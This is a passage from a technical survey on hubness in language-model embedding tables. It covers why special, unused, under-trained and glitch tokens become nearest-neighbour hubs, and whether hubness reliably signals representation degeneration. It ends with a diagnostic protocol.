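| Quemy | input embeddings | nearest by Euclidean distance | the shortest rows |
| Liu, Srinivasan and Penn | hidden states in one text | cosine against length | function words in early layers |

Which tokens become hubs depends as much on the points that supply the lists as on the points that appear in them. Next-token lists come from samples of real text, where common contexts recur, so tokens that fit those contexts account for most of the entries. When tokens are compared with each other, every token in the vocabulary supplies one list, however rare it is, so hubs tend to be tokens close to the many rare ones.

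The two tables also have different functions. Lopardo and colleagues explain that an input vector has to be useful to the model's later layers, while an output vector has to distinguish its token from all the others. *Representational Capacity* reports that, in models with separate tables, a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles to each other.

In Llama, the hubs of the input and output tables look alike. Tokens that combine brackets with line breaks stand out both among the output vectors of Llama-3-8B and among the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B. The measurements in *Representational Capacity* (2026) do not by themselves show that the two tables have different hubs, because rotating a whole table would change the direction of every vector but leave all the neighbour lists intact.

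Models can differ in which tokens are likely hubs, even with the same table and the same measure. Short rows of the embedding matrix are likely hubs under Euclidean distance, and Quemy compared each row's length with how often its token occurs in WikiText-103. In the Pythia models and Kimi K3, rarer tokens tended to have shorter rows. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correlation was reversed, and the shortest rows belonged to frequent tokens.

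## Why do special and unused tokens turn up as hubs?

The largest hubs among OPT's output vectors include its padding token, its mask token, two control characters and a placeholder called "madeupword0000". Nielsen and colleagues found them by listing each token's ten nearest output vectors. Thousands of words have the padding token as a neighbour, though it has nothing in common with them. These five tokens are almost never the correct next token in training, which leaves their vectors in unusual places. Whether this makes them hubs depends on the distance measure, and sometimes on how the software breaks ties.

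### What training signal do special tokens get?

The name of a special token is a poor guide to where its vector ends up. It matters more whether the token occurs in the input and whether it is ever the correct answer. With separate input and output tables, there are four cases:

| Training signal | Typical example | Input vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | reserved placeholder | no gradient | only pushes |
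| Seen only as input | start-of-text marker | trained | only pushes |
| Masked out of the loss | padding | little or no gradient | only pushes |
| Seen constantly | end-of-text marker | trained | pushes and pulls |

The softmax pushes the output vector of every wrong answer away from the current hidden state. This includes padding, which has a score at every position used in training and always counts as a wrong answer there. Training skips the positions where padding would be correct, so nothing ever pulls its output vector towards a hidden state.

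Land and Bartolo describe a clear case of an input-only token in AI21's Jamba model. The start-of-text marker is the only one of more than 1,500 special tokens that shows signs of training, but its probability never rose above about one in 100 million, even when they prompted the model to repeat it.

In a tied table, one row gets both signals.

Special tokens can also get training signal that developers didn't intend. Many mask tokens seem to have occurred in the training data of models that predict the next token, though Land and Bartolo expected them to be completely untrained in these models. They probably came from code and guides about language models, which contain mask tokens as ordinary text.

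Many ordinary vocabulary entries are as unused as the placeholders. The byte values from 245 to 255 never occur in valid UTF-8, but many tokenizers have tokens for them. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens, such as " TheNitrome", which nearly always appears as part of " TheNitromeFan". Other entries are unused because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data. A comment on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* suggests that some Reddit usernames became tokens because their owners had posted huge numbers of comments in a counting forum, and that developers later filtered those comments out of the model's training data. In StarCoder2, a code model, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document about the maximum length of Java variable names.

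### Vectors at the centre or along the mean direction

Suppose that every ordinary token has the vector μ + e, where μ is a part shared by all tokens and e is the token's own part. Both have length 1, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. An unused token has no part of its own, so its vector is some multiple of μ. Compared with an ordinary token, the possibilities are:

| Other vector | Distance | Cosine | Dot product |
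|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary token | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Unused token at 0 | 1.41 | undefined | 0 |
| Unused token at μ | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Unused token at 3μ | 2.24 | 0.71 | 3 |

A token at μ, the centre of the embedding cloud, is a hub by both distance and cosine. If it has drifted to 3μ, it is a hub by cosine and dot product but not by distance, because it is farther from the centre than any ordinary token.

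A token at zero becomes a hub by distance only if the part shared by all the embeddings is short, because the origin then lies near their centre. The shared part is short in most of the recent embedding matrices, since their average cosines are low. This fits Quemy's finding that short rows are the nearest neighbours of almost all other rows in Qwen3.8-27B.

Weight decay can shrink unused input rows to zero, but some training set-ups don't apply it to those rows. Land and Bartolo found rows near zero in OLMo 1.7, which decays the whole embedding matrix. They did not find them in Pythia, which decays only the rows for tokens that occur in the current step, or in the first OLMo, which doesn't decay its embeddings.

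GPT-J, an open model with separate input and output embedding tables, has unused tokens almost exactly at the centre of its input embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, measured how far the input vectors lie from their mean. The average distance was 1.003, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" was only 0.063 away, and more than a dozen other odd tokens were about as close. From these figures, two unrelated ordinary tokens should be about 1.42 apart, while a central token is only about 1.00 from either of them. For two ordinary tokens to be closer to each other than to a central token, the cosine between them, measured from the mean, must be above about 0.5. Many words probably have fewer than ten neighbours that similar, so central tokens fill the remaining places in their ten-nearest-neighbour lists.

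In GPT-2, how close the odd tokens lie to the mean embedding depends on the size of the model. Rumbelow and Watkins found control characters and " TheNitrome" among the closest tokens in the smallest GPT-2, at a distance of about 1.53 compared with an average of 3.39. In GPT-2 XL, the same tokens were among the farthest, at about 3.33 compared with an average of 1.84, and the closest were common words such as " It", " That" and " There". By Euclidean distance, the likely hubs of GPT-2 XL are therefore frequent words, even though the two models share a vocabulary.

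Rumbelow and Watkins also looked up the nearest tokens by cosine and got similar lists of odd tokens for almost any starting token. They wrote that these tokens seemed closer to everything than anything else was, but they did not count in-degrees. If the observation also holds for GPT-2 XL, its unused tokens behave like the one at 3μ.

They suspected that the odd vectors had stayed close to their random starting values. This is plausible for GPT-J's input vectors, which get no gradient if their tokens never appear in the training data. It is less plausible for GPT-2, which uses the same vectors for input and output, so every prediction gives all of them a gradient.

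A central output vector also has a consequence for prediction. Suppose that the output vector u₀ is a weighted average of other output vectors, u₀ = Σ aᵢuᵢ, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its score for any hidden state h is then

u₀ · h = Σ aᵢ (uᵢ · h),

which can't exceed the highest score among the others. Such a token can be a neighbour of thousands of tokens, but it can never be the model's single most probable next token. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked models to repeat 85 odd tokens, the smallest GPT-2 managed 18 and GPT-2 XL managed 43, as one would expect if the smaller model's central vectors hold it back. But GPT-J managed only 17, and the position of its input vectors can't limit its output scores in this way. Central vectors are therefore not the only reason that models fail to repeat these tokens.

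In OPT, the unused tokens seem to be both central and aligned with the mean. The padding token, the mask token and "madeupword0000" remain among the five largest hubs after Nielsen and colleagues scale all output vectors to length 1, so their short length can't fully explain why they are hubs. None of the three is in the top five by dot product, where the largest hubs include "20439", "Vaults" and "Depths". The special tokens' vectors probably point in the shared direction but are shorter than those of the largest dot-product hubs.

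### A block of identical vectors

A hub can also result from the way software handles ties. Suppose that a vocabulary contains 250 reserved tokens with exactly the same vector, far from all other tokens. Let k be 10, and let the software break ties by choosing the lowest index. Each reserved token then has 249 others at distance zero and has to pick ten:

- tokens 11 to 250 all pick tokens 1 to 10;
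- each of tokens 1 to 10 picks the other nine and token 11.

Tokens 1 to 10 therefore each have an in-degree of 240 + 9 = 249. Token 11 has an in-degree of 10, and the remaining 239 tokens have zero, for a total of 2,500 edges. By the threshold of 100, the block contains ten hubs, but they differ from the 239 antihubs only in their index numbers. If the software broke ties at random instead, each token would have an in-degree of about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.

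Merging identical vectors into one point before counting avoids this. The merged point's ten edges then go to ten different neighbours, and every edge it receives comes from a token outside the block.

Merging matters even more if the block is at the centre of the cloud. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and the reserved vector is the nearest neighbour of all 128,006 tokens outside the block. Breaking ties by lowest index gives ten hubs, each with an in-degree of 128,255. Breaking them at random gives 250 hubs, each with an in-degree of about 5,130. Merging leaves one hub with an in-degree of 128,006, and the other nine places in each list go to tokens that the block had displaced.

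Ties don't explain OPT's largest hub, which has an in-degree of 49,567. In a block of tied tokens far from other tokens, no member can have an in-degree above the size of the block minus one. Ten tied tokens at the centre could each have an in-degree of 49,567, but they would need to receive about 496,000 edges in total. All 121 of OPT's hubs together receive only about 354,000, calculated from the averages that Nielsen and colleagues report.

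Llama 3 8B shows how a real block can arise. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2024), Daniel Han, who develops the fine-tuning software Unsloth, warned that the base model has untrained special tokens, including the reserved ones numbered 0 to 250. Some have embeddings of zero, and Han thinks Meta's team set them to zero on purpose. According to *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a modified copy of the model, three chat markers are zero in both tables. If their output vectors really are zero, someone must have reset them or excluded them from the softmax, which would otherwise have pushed them away from zero during training.

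Zero vectors can cause errors in fine-tuning, so Han recommends replacing untrained rows with the mean of the trained ones. Doing this for every reserved token puts about 250 identical vectors at the point with the smallest average squared distance to the trained tokens. The repaired model could therefore have very large hubs, even though the trained tokens' vectors had not changed.

Exact matching is not enough to merge approximate duplicates such as BERT's placeholders. A distance cutoff well below the usual distance between BERT's other tokens would identify them, and researchers should report the cutoff they use along with the hub count.

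### Do the hubs match the under-trained tokens?

Land and Bartolo searched for under-trained tokens without counting neighbours. For models with a tied table, they averaged the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, then ranked the rest of the vocabulary by cosine similarity to that average. For most models with separate tables, they ranked tokens by the length of their input vectors. They prompted each model to repeat the top 2% of candidates and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

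Few such tokens fall outside the top of the ranking. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts for almost the whole OLMo 1.7 vocabulary, 191 tokens met the criterion, and 175 of them were in the top 2% of the ranking.

They also tested whether a direction shared by the whole vocabulary interferes with the method. Subtracting the mean vector before applying the method raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B, but changed it by at most nine in six other models. The unused tokens therefore share an offset from the mean, although cosine similarity doesn't measure its size.

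Some of the confirmed under-trained tokens are probably also hubs. In Mistral's models, the main under-trained tokens are punctuation strings that end in a carriage return, and a Limbu-script character is also among the most under-trained. Four of Mistral's five largest hubs after scaling are punctuation strings of this kind, and the fifth is a Limbu character.

But most under-trained tokens are not hubs. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Nielsen and colleagues counted only 154 hubs by Euclidean distance, so at least 402 of the 556 are not hubs by that measure. Many unused tokens in the same region can't all have a high in-degree unless they are also near much of the vocabulary.

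Pythia has the opposite pattern, with 219 hubs but only 14 confirmed tokens. One reason may be that Land and Bartolo left out tokens that the tokenizer never produces. In OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer, they found over 200 such tokens made of spaces and line breaks. Pythia's largest hubs are tokens of this kind.

However, many of these tokens had occurred in OLMo's training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software. So a model may have been trained on a token even if today's tokenizer never produces it.

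### Searching for glitch tokens with a neighbour graph

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, built a nearest-neighbour graph to find glitch tokens, meaning tokens that a model fails to repeat, spell or measure correctly. Their tool, GlitchHunter, works in rounds:

1. It links two tokens if either is among the other's 50 nearest neighbours, and gives closer pairs a higher weight.
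2. It splits the graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many internal links.
3. It asks the model to repeat a 5% sample of each cluster and drops the clusters without glitch tokens.
4. It rebuilds the graph from the remaining tokens and stops when a round removes nothing.

Across eight models, an average of 99.44% of the tokens the search reported were glitch tokens, and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens. It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token.

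GlitchHunter works because glitch tokens tend to lie near one another. Its links have no direction, so it doesn't use in-degrees and isn't a hub detector. Li and colleagues also tried reporting every token in the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding table. Only 30% of those tokens were glitch tokens, though that is still far more than the 3% in a random sample.

Glitch tokens are a much broader group than under-trained ones. The results for Llama-2-7B-chat imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B. Glitch tokens also made up about 2 to 3% of the text in three collections of fine-tuning data, so some of them must be common. A model can have difficulty spelling a token or counting its characters even if the token appeared often in its training data.

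### How fine-tuning can change the signal

A token can lose its training signal after the main training run. In *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax investigated a model that could state facts about the singer Ma Jiaqi but could not write the name. The token for "Jiaqi" had appeared in fewer than five fine-tuning examples. Its input vector hardly changed during fine-tuning, but its output vector changed more than almost any other token's.

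Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of that output vector were mostly other personal names. Afterwards, they included markers for tool calls and file editing, along with encoding debris. Each special token in the list gains an incoming edge. But MiniMax shows the list for only one name, so it isn't clear whether the markers became hubs.

MiniMax then tested the cause by adding about 500 conversations in which the model had to copy shuffled lists of tokens, so that every token in the vocabulary was a correct answer at least 20 times. The number of output vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.95 to their values before fine-tuning fell from 9,805 to zero, and the model could write the name again. This is strong evidence that the output vectors drifted because their tokens were so rarely the correct answer.

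### First tokens with very long hidden states

The first token of a text, often a start-of-text marker, can also have an extremely long hidden state. This usually happens whichever token comes first, so it has little to do with that token's row in either table. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) found that, in a range of recent models, a direction calculated from a linear approximation of each layer predicts the sudden growth in length. The length later drops just as suddenly. Later tokens can also develop very long hidden states, but through a different series of computations.

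Whether the first token is a hub depends entirely on the measure. Suppose that its hidden state has a length of 1,000 and all others have a length of 10:

| Pair | Cosine | Distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar ordinary states | 0.90 | 4.5 | 90 |
| An ordinary state and the first token | 0.05 | 999.5 | 500 |

By Euclidean distance, the first token is far from everything and has an in-degree of zero. Cosine similarity ignores its length, and a cosine of 0.05 is too low to put it in most neighbor lists. By dot product, however, it ranks above even a very similar ordinary state once its cosine exceeds 0.009. This makes it a hub for every state that points even slightly in its direction, but it ranks last for states that point slightly away from it.

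Combining hidden states from many texts changes the result for Euclidean distance. If the same few coordinates dominate the hidden state of every first token, these states lie close together and far from the rest. They then fill one another's neighbour lists, just as the block of reserved tokens does.

The high dot products don't necessarily mean that the model treats the first token as similar to the others. Most current models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before computing attention or next-token scores, which removes most of the difference in length. First tokens often attract a lot of attention, but the model computes attention from separate query and key vectors, so a researcher can't infer it from dot products between the raw hidden states.

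## Is hubness a reliable sign of representation degeneration?

High k-skewness is a reliable sign of a degenerate embedding table only if hubs are common in degenerate tables and rare in healthy ones. A link between hubs and degeneration is plausible because some of the largest hubs in OPT and Mistral are under-trained tokens. The link also has to hold for a particular kind of degeneration, because a shared direction, few effective dimensions and near-duplicate rare tokens are different faults.

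### Hubs without degeneration

An isotropic Gaussian table in high dimensions has none of the three faults, yet it has strong Euclidean hubs. Trained models also have harmless hubs, since their prediction hubs are mostly frequent words that are plausible in the context.

Hubs are normal in good image representations too. Salvy and colleagues found them in every image encoder they examined. Even in the least affected case, DINOv2 on the ImageNet photo collection, the top 1% of images appeared more than four times as often as the average image in lists of five nearest neighbours, and 10% of images were antihubs. Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would be antihubs. If almost every set of vectors has hubs, their presence is weak evidence that a particular set is damaged.

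Most of the short rows that act as hubs in many embedding matrices have been trained, although they look like better evidence of damage. Quemy compared the shortest tenth of rows in two Pythia models with their values before training. These rows had moved as far as the others, and their average cosine to their starting values was only 0.02. In GPT-2, 50 of the 97 tokens that prompting had confirmed as under-trained were among the shortest tenth, about five times as many as expected by chance. But that tenth contains about 5,000 tokens, so the confirmed ones make up only 1% of it.

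Short rows and a shared direction may occur in different models. Each of the ten untied embedding matrices in Quemy's study had between 278 and 3,924 rows less than half as long as its median row. The three tied matrices had none, although tied matrices tend to have higher average cosines. Quemy suggests that tying prevents very short rows because it updates every row at every step. Thirteen matrices from seven model families are too few to confirm this.

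The Gaussian tables that Hu matched to each model can't rule out anisotropy as the cause of hubs, because they keep the model's shared direction and dominant dimensions. Testing whether anisotropy is the cause requires a comparison that removes one or both.

### Fewer dimensions usually mean fewer hubs

For the second kind of degeneration, the inference often points the wrong way. Suppose that the vectors are Gaussian, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along their principal axes. The squared distance between two random vectors then has a mean of 2Σλᵢ and a variance of 8Σλᵢ². Its standard deviation relative to its mean is

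√(8Σλᵢ²) / (2Σλᵢ) = √(2 / k_eff),

where k_eff is the effective number of dimensions, as in IsoScore. As it falls, distances become less concentrated, and central points lose their advantage. If a Gaussian table with 100 equal dimensions lost 80 of them, its k-skewness would fall from about 19 to about 2, going by the measurements of Radovanović and colleagues. The hub score would improve because the table had collapsed.

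Hubs can also hide a low dimension from the methods that researchers use to measure it. One such method, TwoNN, estimates intrinsic dimension from the ratio μ of each point's second-nearest distance to its nearest distance:

estimated dimension = N / Σ log μᵢ,

where N is the number of points. If every ratio were 1.2, the estimate would be about 5. If every ratio were 1.01, it would be about 100. Where short rows act as hubs, a token's two nearest neighbours are usually both short rows at nearly the same distance, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate becomes far too high.

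Quemy repeated an experiment by Kataiwa and colleagues, who had used a similar method with five neighbours. The estimated dimension of the embedding matrix rose from 27 in Pythia-160M to 122 in Pythia-12B, so larger models appeared to use many more dimensions. After the shortest tenth of rows was removed, the estimates were 10 and 17. Scaling all rows to length 1 instead gave similar estimates of 11 and 17.

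Very few rows can cause the error. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of Pythia-160M's rows, the estimated dimension was 10. Putting the 27 surplus rows back raised it to 26. In this case, strong hubness made a low-dimensional table look less degenerate than it was.

### Degeneration without hubs

A shared direction needn't produce hubs, since shifting all vectors equally leaves every Euclidean neighbour list unchanged. Near-duplicates needn't produce them either. If a vocabulary collapses into tight, widely separated groups of 11 tokens, then at k = 10 each token's nearest neighbours are the other ten members of its group, so every token has an in-degree of exactly 10. The Robin Hood score is 0 and there are no antihubs. Both results are the best possible, even though each token is almost indistinguishable from ten others.

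Something similar seems to happen to rare words in translation models. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Target Embeddings for Continuous-Output Neural Machine Translation*, Tokarchuk and Niculae (2023) studied models that predict a vector and choose the token whose own vector is closest by cosine. The token vectors are frozen. Researchers usually take them from an ordinary translation model because they assume that giving related words similar vectors helps.

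Tokarchuk and Niculae tested this assumption by replacing the pre-trained vectors with random ones, drawn uniformly from a sphere in 128 dimensions. They also tried mixing the two, adding 0.9 times the pre-trained vector to 0.1 times a random one and scaling the result to length 1. The table shows BLEU scores, and its column headings give the number of training sentence pairs. Greedy search always takes the best next token, while beam search keeps the five best partial translations.

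| Token vectors | English–Turkish (207,000) | Romanian–English (612,000) | English–German (9.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, greedy search | 10.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Pre-trained, beam search | 10.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Random, beam search | 8.9 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Mixed, beam search | 10.4 | 29.5 | 32.0 |
| Ordinary softmax model | 12.3 | 31.7 | 33.1 |

Random vectors did worse with little training data, nearly as well with more, and better on the largest data set. Their advantage was greatest for rare tokens, which the model with random vectors predicted much better than even the ordinary softmax model did.

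This may be because most rare tokens in all three pre-trained tables pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour, which was usually another rare token. With random vectors, the cosine between nearest neighbours was about 0.4 for both common and rare tokens. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9999 are only 0.8° apart, so an error of 0.4° towards the other vector is enough to make the model choose the wrong token. At a cosine of 0.4, the vectors are 66° apart, and the error can reach 33° before the model chooses wrongly.

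The mixture works by the same principle, separating near-duplicates while preserving most of the similarities between related words. If two tokens have identical pre-trained vectors, adding the random parts moves them about 9° apart, but the angle between two tokens with a cosine of 0.5 barely changes. Clumping may also explain why beam search hurt the English–German model with pre-trained vectors. When many tokens surround the right one, a wider search mostly adds wrong candidates.

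Tokarchuk and Niculae call the clumping "related but different" from hubness. A rare word can lie very close to one other rare word without being close to the rest of the vocabulary, so methods that reduce hubness would not necessarily separate the pair. The study shows that near-duplicates can do harm, but Tokarchuk and Niculae didn't report in-degrees, so their distinction between near-duplicates and hubs rests on argument alone. Their pre-trained tables may have had hubs as well.

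The harm also depends on how a model uses its vectors. A model that compares only directions can barely separate two tokens that are 0.8° apart, but a softmax model also uses length. If both output vectors have a length of 10, they are 0.14 apart. A hidden state of length 20 that points along their difference gives the tokens scores 2.8 apart, which makes one about 17 times as probable as the other. So a softmax model may still distinguish two tokens even when their output vectors have a very high cosine similarity.

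### Does reducing hubness improve representations?

The best evidence for inferring degeneration from hubness comes from sentence embeddings, where Nielsen and Hansen reduced hubness and checked whether the neighbours became more useful. They trained 540 models that turn a text into a single vector, and also tested four existing models trained on more data. A classifier assigned each test text a topic based on the topics of its nearest neighbours.

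They mainly tested two corrections. The first, called f-norm, ranks the values in each dimension and replaces them with random draws from a standard Gaussian, arranged in the same order. For example, the values 5, 100 and 7 might become −0.9, 1.1 and 0.2. This replacement centres the data, gives each dimension the same spread and reduces extreme values. F-norm then scales each vector to length 1.

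Mutual proximity changes how we compare vectors, but not the vectors themselves. It counts two texts as close only if the distance between them is small relative to each text's distances to other texts. Suppose that text x is 8 units from a hub and 8.2 from another text, y. Distances from x and from y average 10, distances from the hub average 8.5, and all have a standard deviation of 1. If we treat the distances as independent and Gaussian, the chance that another text is farther than 8 units away is 0.977 for x but only 0.691 for the hub. The product, 0.68, is the mutual proximity of x and the hub. For x and y, it is 0.964 × 0.964, or 0.93, so y becomes the closer neighbour.

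These are the results for one of the existing models, multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1, on a collection of newsgroup posts:

| Correction | k-skewness | Robin Hood score | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 0.37 | 31.8% |
| f-norm | 2.15 | 0.34 | 31.6% |
| Mutual proximity | 13.06 | 0.28 | 29.2% |
| Both | 1.89 | 0.30 | 28.9% |

Together, the corrections reduced k-skewness by 75% and error by 9% (about three percentage points). Used alone, f-norm produced nearly all of the fall in k-skewness but almost none of the improvement in error. Mutual proximity alone nearly doubled k-skewness but produced most of the improvement in error. The other three existing models showed the same pattern.

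This is probably because k-skewness depends heavily on the largest hubs, and the largest hubs remaining after mutual proximity were blank documents. With f-norm added, all the blank documents had in-degrees between 4 and 17. F-norm also separates identical vectors, because it gives tied values different random draws, so some of its large effect on k-skewness may be unrelated to how the model represents real text.

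The Robin Hood score followed the error more closely in this model, but it isn't a reliable measure of quality across data sets. On AG News, a collection of news stories, the same model had a higher score (0.59) but a much lower error (8.1%).

K-skewness has some value as a warning about neighbour lists, because high values helped predict when the corrections would work. Among the models Nielsen and Hansen trained, applying both corrections reduced the error of every model with a k-skewness above 3, on all three data sets. Of 96 such models on AG News, 91 improved by more than half a percentage point. The four existing models had a k-skewness of about 2 on AG News and on questions from Yahoo Answers, and their errors there hardly changed.

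Hubness is weaker evidence of degenerate vectors than of poor neighbour lists. Mutual proximity uses only the distances between the original vectors, so the distinctions that improved the classifier must already have been in those vectors, even though the uncorrected neighbour lists didn't reflect them. The benefits of f-norm are harder to attribute, because it also removes a shared direction and dominant coordinates. In the newsgroup data, f-norm improved 506 of the 540 trained models even when a linear support vector machine did the classifying. That classifier draws a flat boundary between classes and uses no neighbour lists, so the improvement can't come from better lists. All these vectors represent whole texts, so the result may not carry over to a table of token embeddings.

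In text retrieval, hubs can accompany a real loss of distinctions between passages. *HypRAG* (2026) studies retrieval in hyperbolic space, a curved space where distance from the origin can help represent a hierarchy. It argues that some ways of combining token vectors into one passage vector pull passages towards the origin, which makes them central and erases some of the information about the hierarchy. When each passage was represented by the vector of a single special token, 97.45% of 100,000 passages never reached the top ten for any of 6,980 queries. With only 69,800 places to fill, at least 30% of passages had to miss out, but about 2,550 passages filled every place, averaging roughly 27 each. A method designed to preserve distance from the origin cut k-skewness to a quarter of its value under ordinary averaging.

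In other cases, clumped representations mainly slow the system down. Tokarchuk, Troshin and Niculae (2025), in *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation*, studied translation systems that look up similar hidden states in a store of millions. To save time, the software sorts the states into clusters and searches only the nearest few. If the states clump together, some clusters become very large and slow to search. Fine-tuning the model to spread out its hidden states made lookups up to five times faster but improved translation only slightly.

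Neighbour lists can remain informative even when embeddings share a very strong common direction. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of overlap between languages. The measure based on nearest neighbours best predicted how well training on English tasks carried over to other languages, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

### Moving similar tokens apart

If a model relied on links between similar tokens, removing the links should disrupt its text. Hu tested this in Qwen3-8B by changing each row of the embedding matrix slightly. For a row with direction ê, the new row was

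(original length) × (0.99 ê + 0.14 u),

where u is a direction at a right angle to ê. The length stays the same, and the new row is about 8° from the old one. In the random version of the edit, each token got its own random u. In the targeted version, u pointed away from the token's neighbours in the similarity graph.

The random edit removed 9% of the graph's links and the targeted edit removed 92%, reducing the average number of links per token from 2.62 to 0.20. Such a small edit can remove so many links because many of them join tokens that are only moderately similar. If two tokens have a cosine of 0.35 and each moves 8° directly away from the other, their cosine falls to about 0.07. A pair starting at 0.99 would still be at 0.91, so the surviving links probably include the most similar tokens.

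The model remained fluent after both the random edit and the specific edit. On two prompts, the two edited models were indistinguishable in how much their text repeated itself, how often consecutive tokens were linked in the original graph, how concentrated the tokens were in that graph, and the layer at which predictions settled.

The result suggests that Qwen3-8B doesn't depend on these links while generating text, which makes sense because the model looks up each token's own row and never searches for its neighbours. The edit preserves 99% of each row's component in its original direction, and the later layers evidently tolerate the change. A token's degree can therefore change drastically with little effect on the output.

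But the experiment doesn't show that similarity between tokens is useless. Similar vectors may help a model during training, when it can apply what it learns about one word to another. The four statistics don't measure whether the text was correct, and small losses could easily go unnoticed on two prompts. Hu edited only the input vectors, not the output vectors that determine the scores. The links also come from a threshold graph, and Hu did not report how the edit affected in-degrees in a nearest-neighbour graph.

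### Hubness and degeneration case by case

The first four cases in this table are artificial and use Euclidean distance. A question mark means that the study did not report the property.

| Case | Hubs | Shared direction | Few effective dimensions | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian in 768 dimensions | strong | no | no | no |
| Evenly covered sphere far from the origin | none | yes | no | no |
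| Gaussian confined to 3 of 768 dimensions | none | no | yes | yes, from crowding |
| Tight groups of 11, spread evenly, at k = 10 | none | no | no | yes |
| Output vectors of OPT-6.7B (Nielsen and colleagues) | strong | ? | ? | ? |
| Pre-trained target vectors (Tokarchuk and Niculae) | ? | ? | ? | yes |
| Unconstrained English–German embeddings (Tokarchuk and colleagues) | ? | yes | ? | yes |

The artificial cases prove that each fault can occur without hubs and that hubs can occur without any of the faults, but they don't show how often either happens in trained models. To find out, researchers would need to measure all four properties on the same tables, and each study of real tables has measured only one or two.

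### A diagnostic protocol

The following checks would separate the possible causes of a high hub count and measure degeneration directly.

1. **Merge duplicates, but record them.** Remove surplus rows, then merge identical and nearly identical vectors into single points before counting. Report the cutoff and the number of tokens merged, because a large number is itself a sign of degeneration. Check again after scaling rows to length 1. GLM-4.7 has 485 rows that are almost zero and share a single direction, so scaling turns them into a new block of near-duplicates.

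2. **Count before and after centring.** Centring can't change Euclidean in-degrees, so any change there points to an error in the code. If hubs disappear under cosine similarity after centring, the shared direction was probably responsible. If Euclidean hubs disappear after centring and then scaling to length 1, differences in distance from the mean were responsible. Hubs that survive both may lie near the centres of local clusters.

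3. **Compare with several random tables.** Use both an isotropic Gaussian and one with the model's mean and covariance. To test the role of anisotropy, also centre the real table, give its principal directions equal variance and count again. A table with random directions but the real row lengths isolates the effect of short rows.

4. **Look at the hubs themselves.** Print the largest hubs and look up how often they occur in the model's own training data, if it is available. Then remove the largest few and repeat the count. If k-skewness collapses, the original score described those few tokens and not the vocabulary.

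5. **Measure nearest-neighbour similarity by frequency.** Sort the tokens by frequency, divide them into bins of about 500, and plot the typical cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour in each bin. A rise towards 1 among the rare tokens reveals near-duplicates whether or not there are hubs. For V random directions in d dimensions, the expected value is roughly √(2 ln V / d). That gives about 0.4 for the tables of Tokarchuk and Niculae, as they found, but only 0.07 for 100,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. The same cosine can therefore be ordinary in one table and remarkable in another.

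6. **Measure the other two faults directly.** For the shared direction, use the average cosine. For the number of dimensions in use, take the singular values σᵢ of the centred table, divide each by their sum to get pᵢ, and compute the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). It equals d when all d singular values are equal and 1 when only one is above zero.

7. **Test whether the model has lost anything.** Compare accuracy on rare and common tokens, since a more even geometry doesn't guarantee better results. In one of Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae's experiments, an image classifier with 200 classes compared each image with one fixed vector per class. In 200 dimensions, the method that pushed these vectors farthest apart reached an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 43% for methods that left them slightly closer together.
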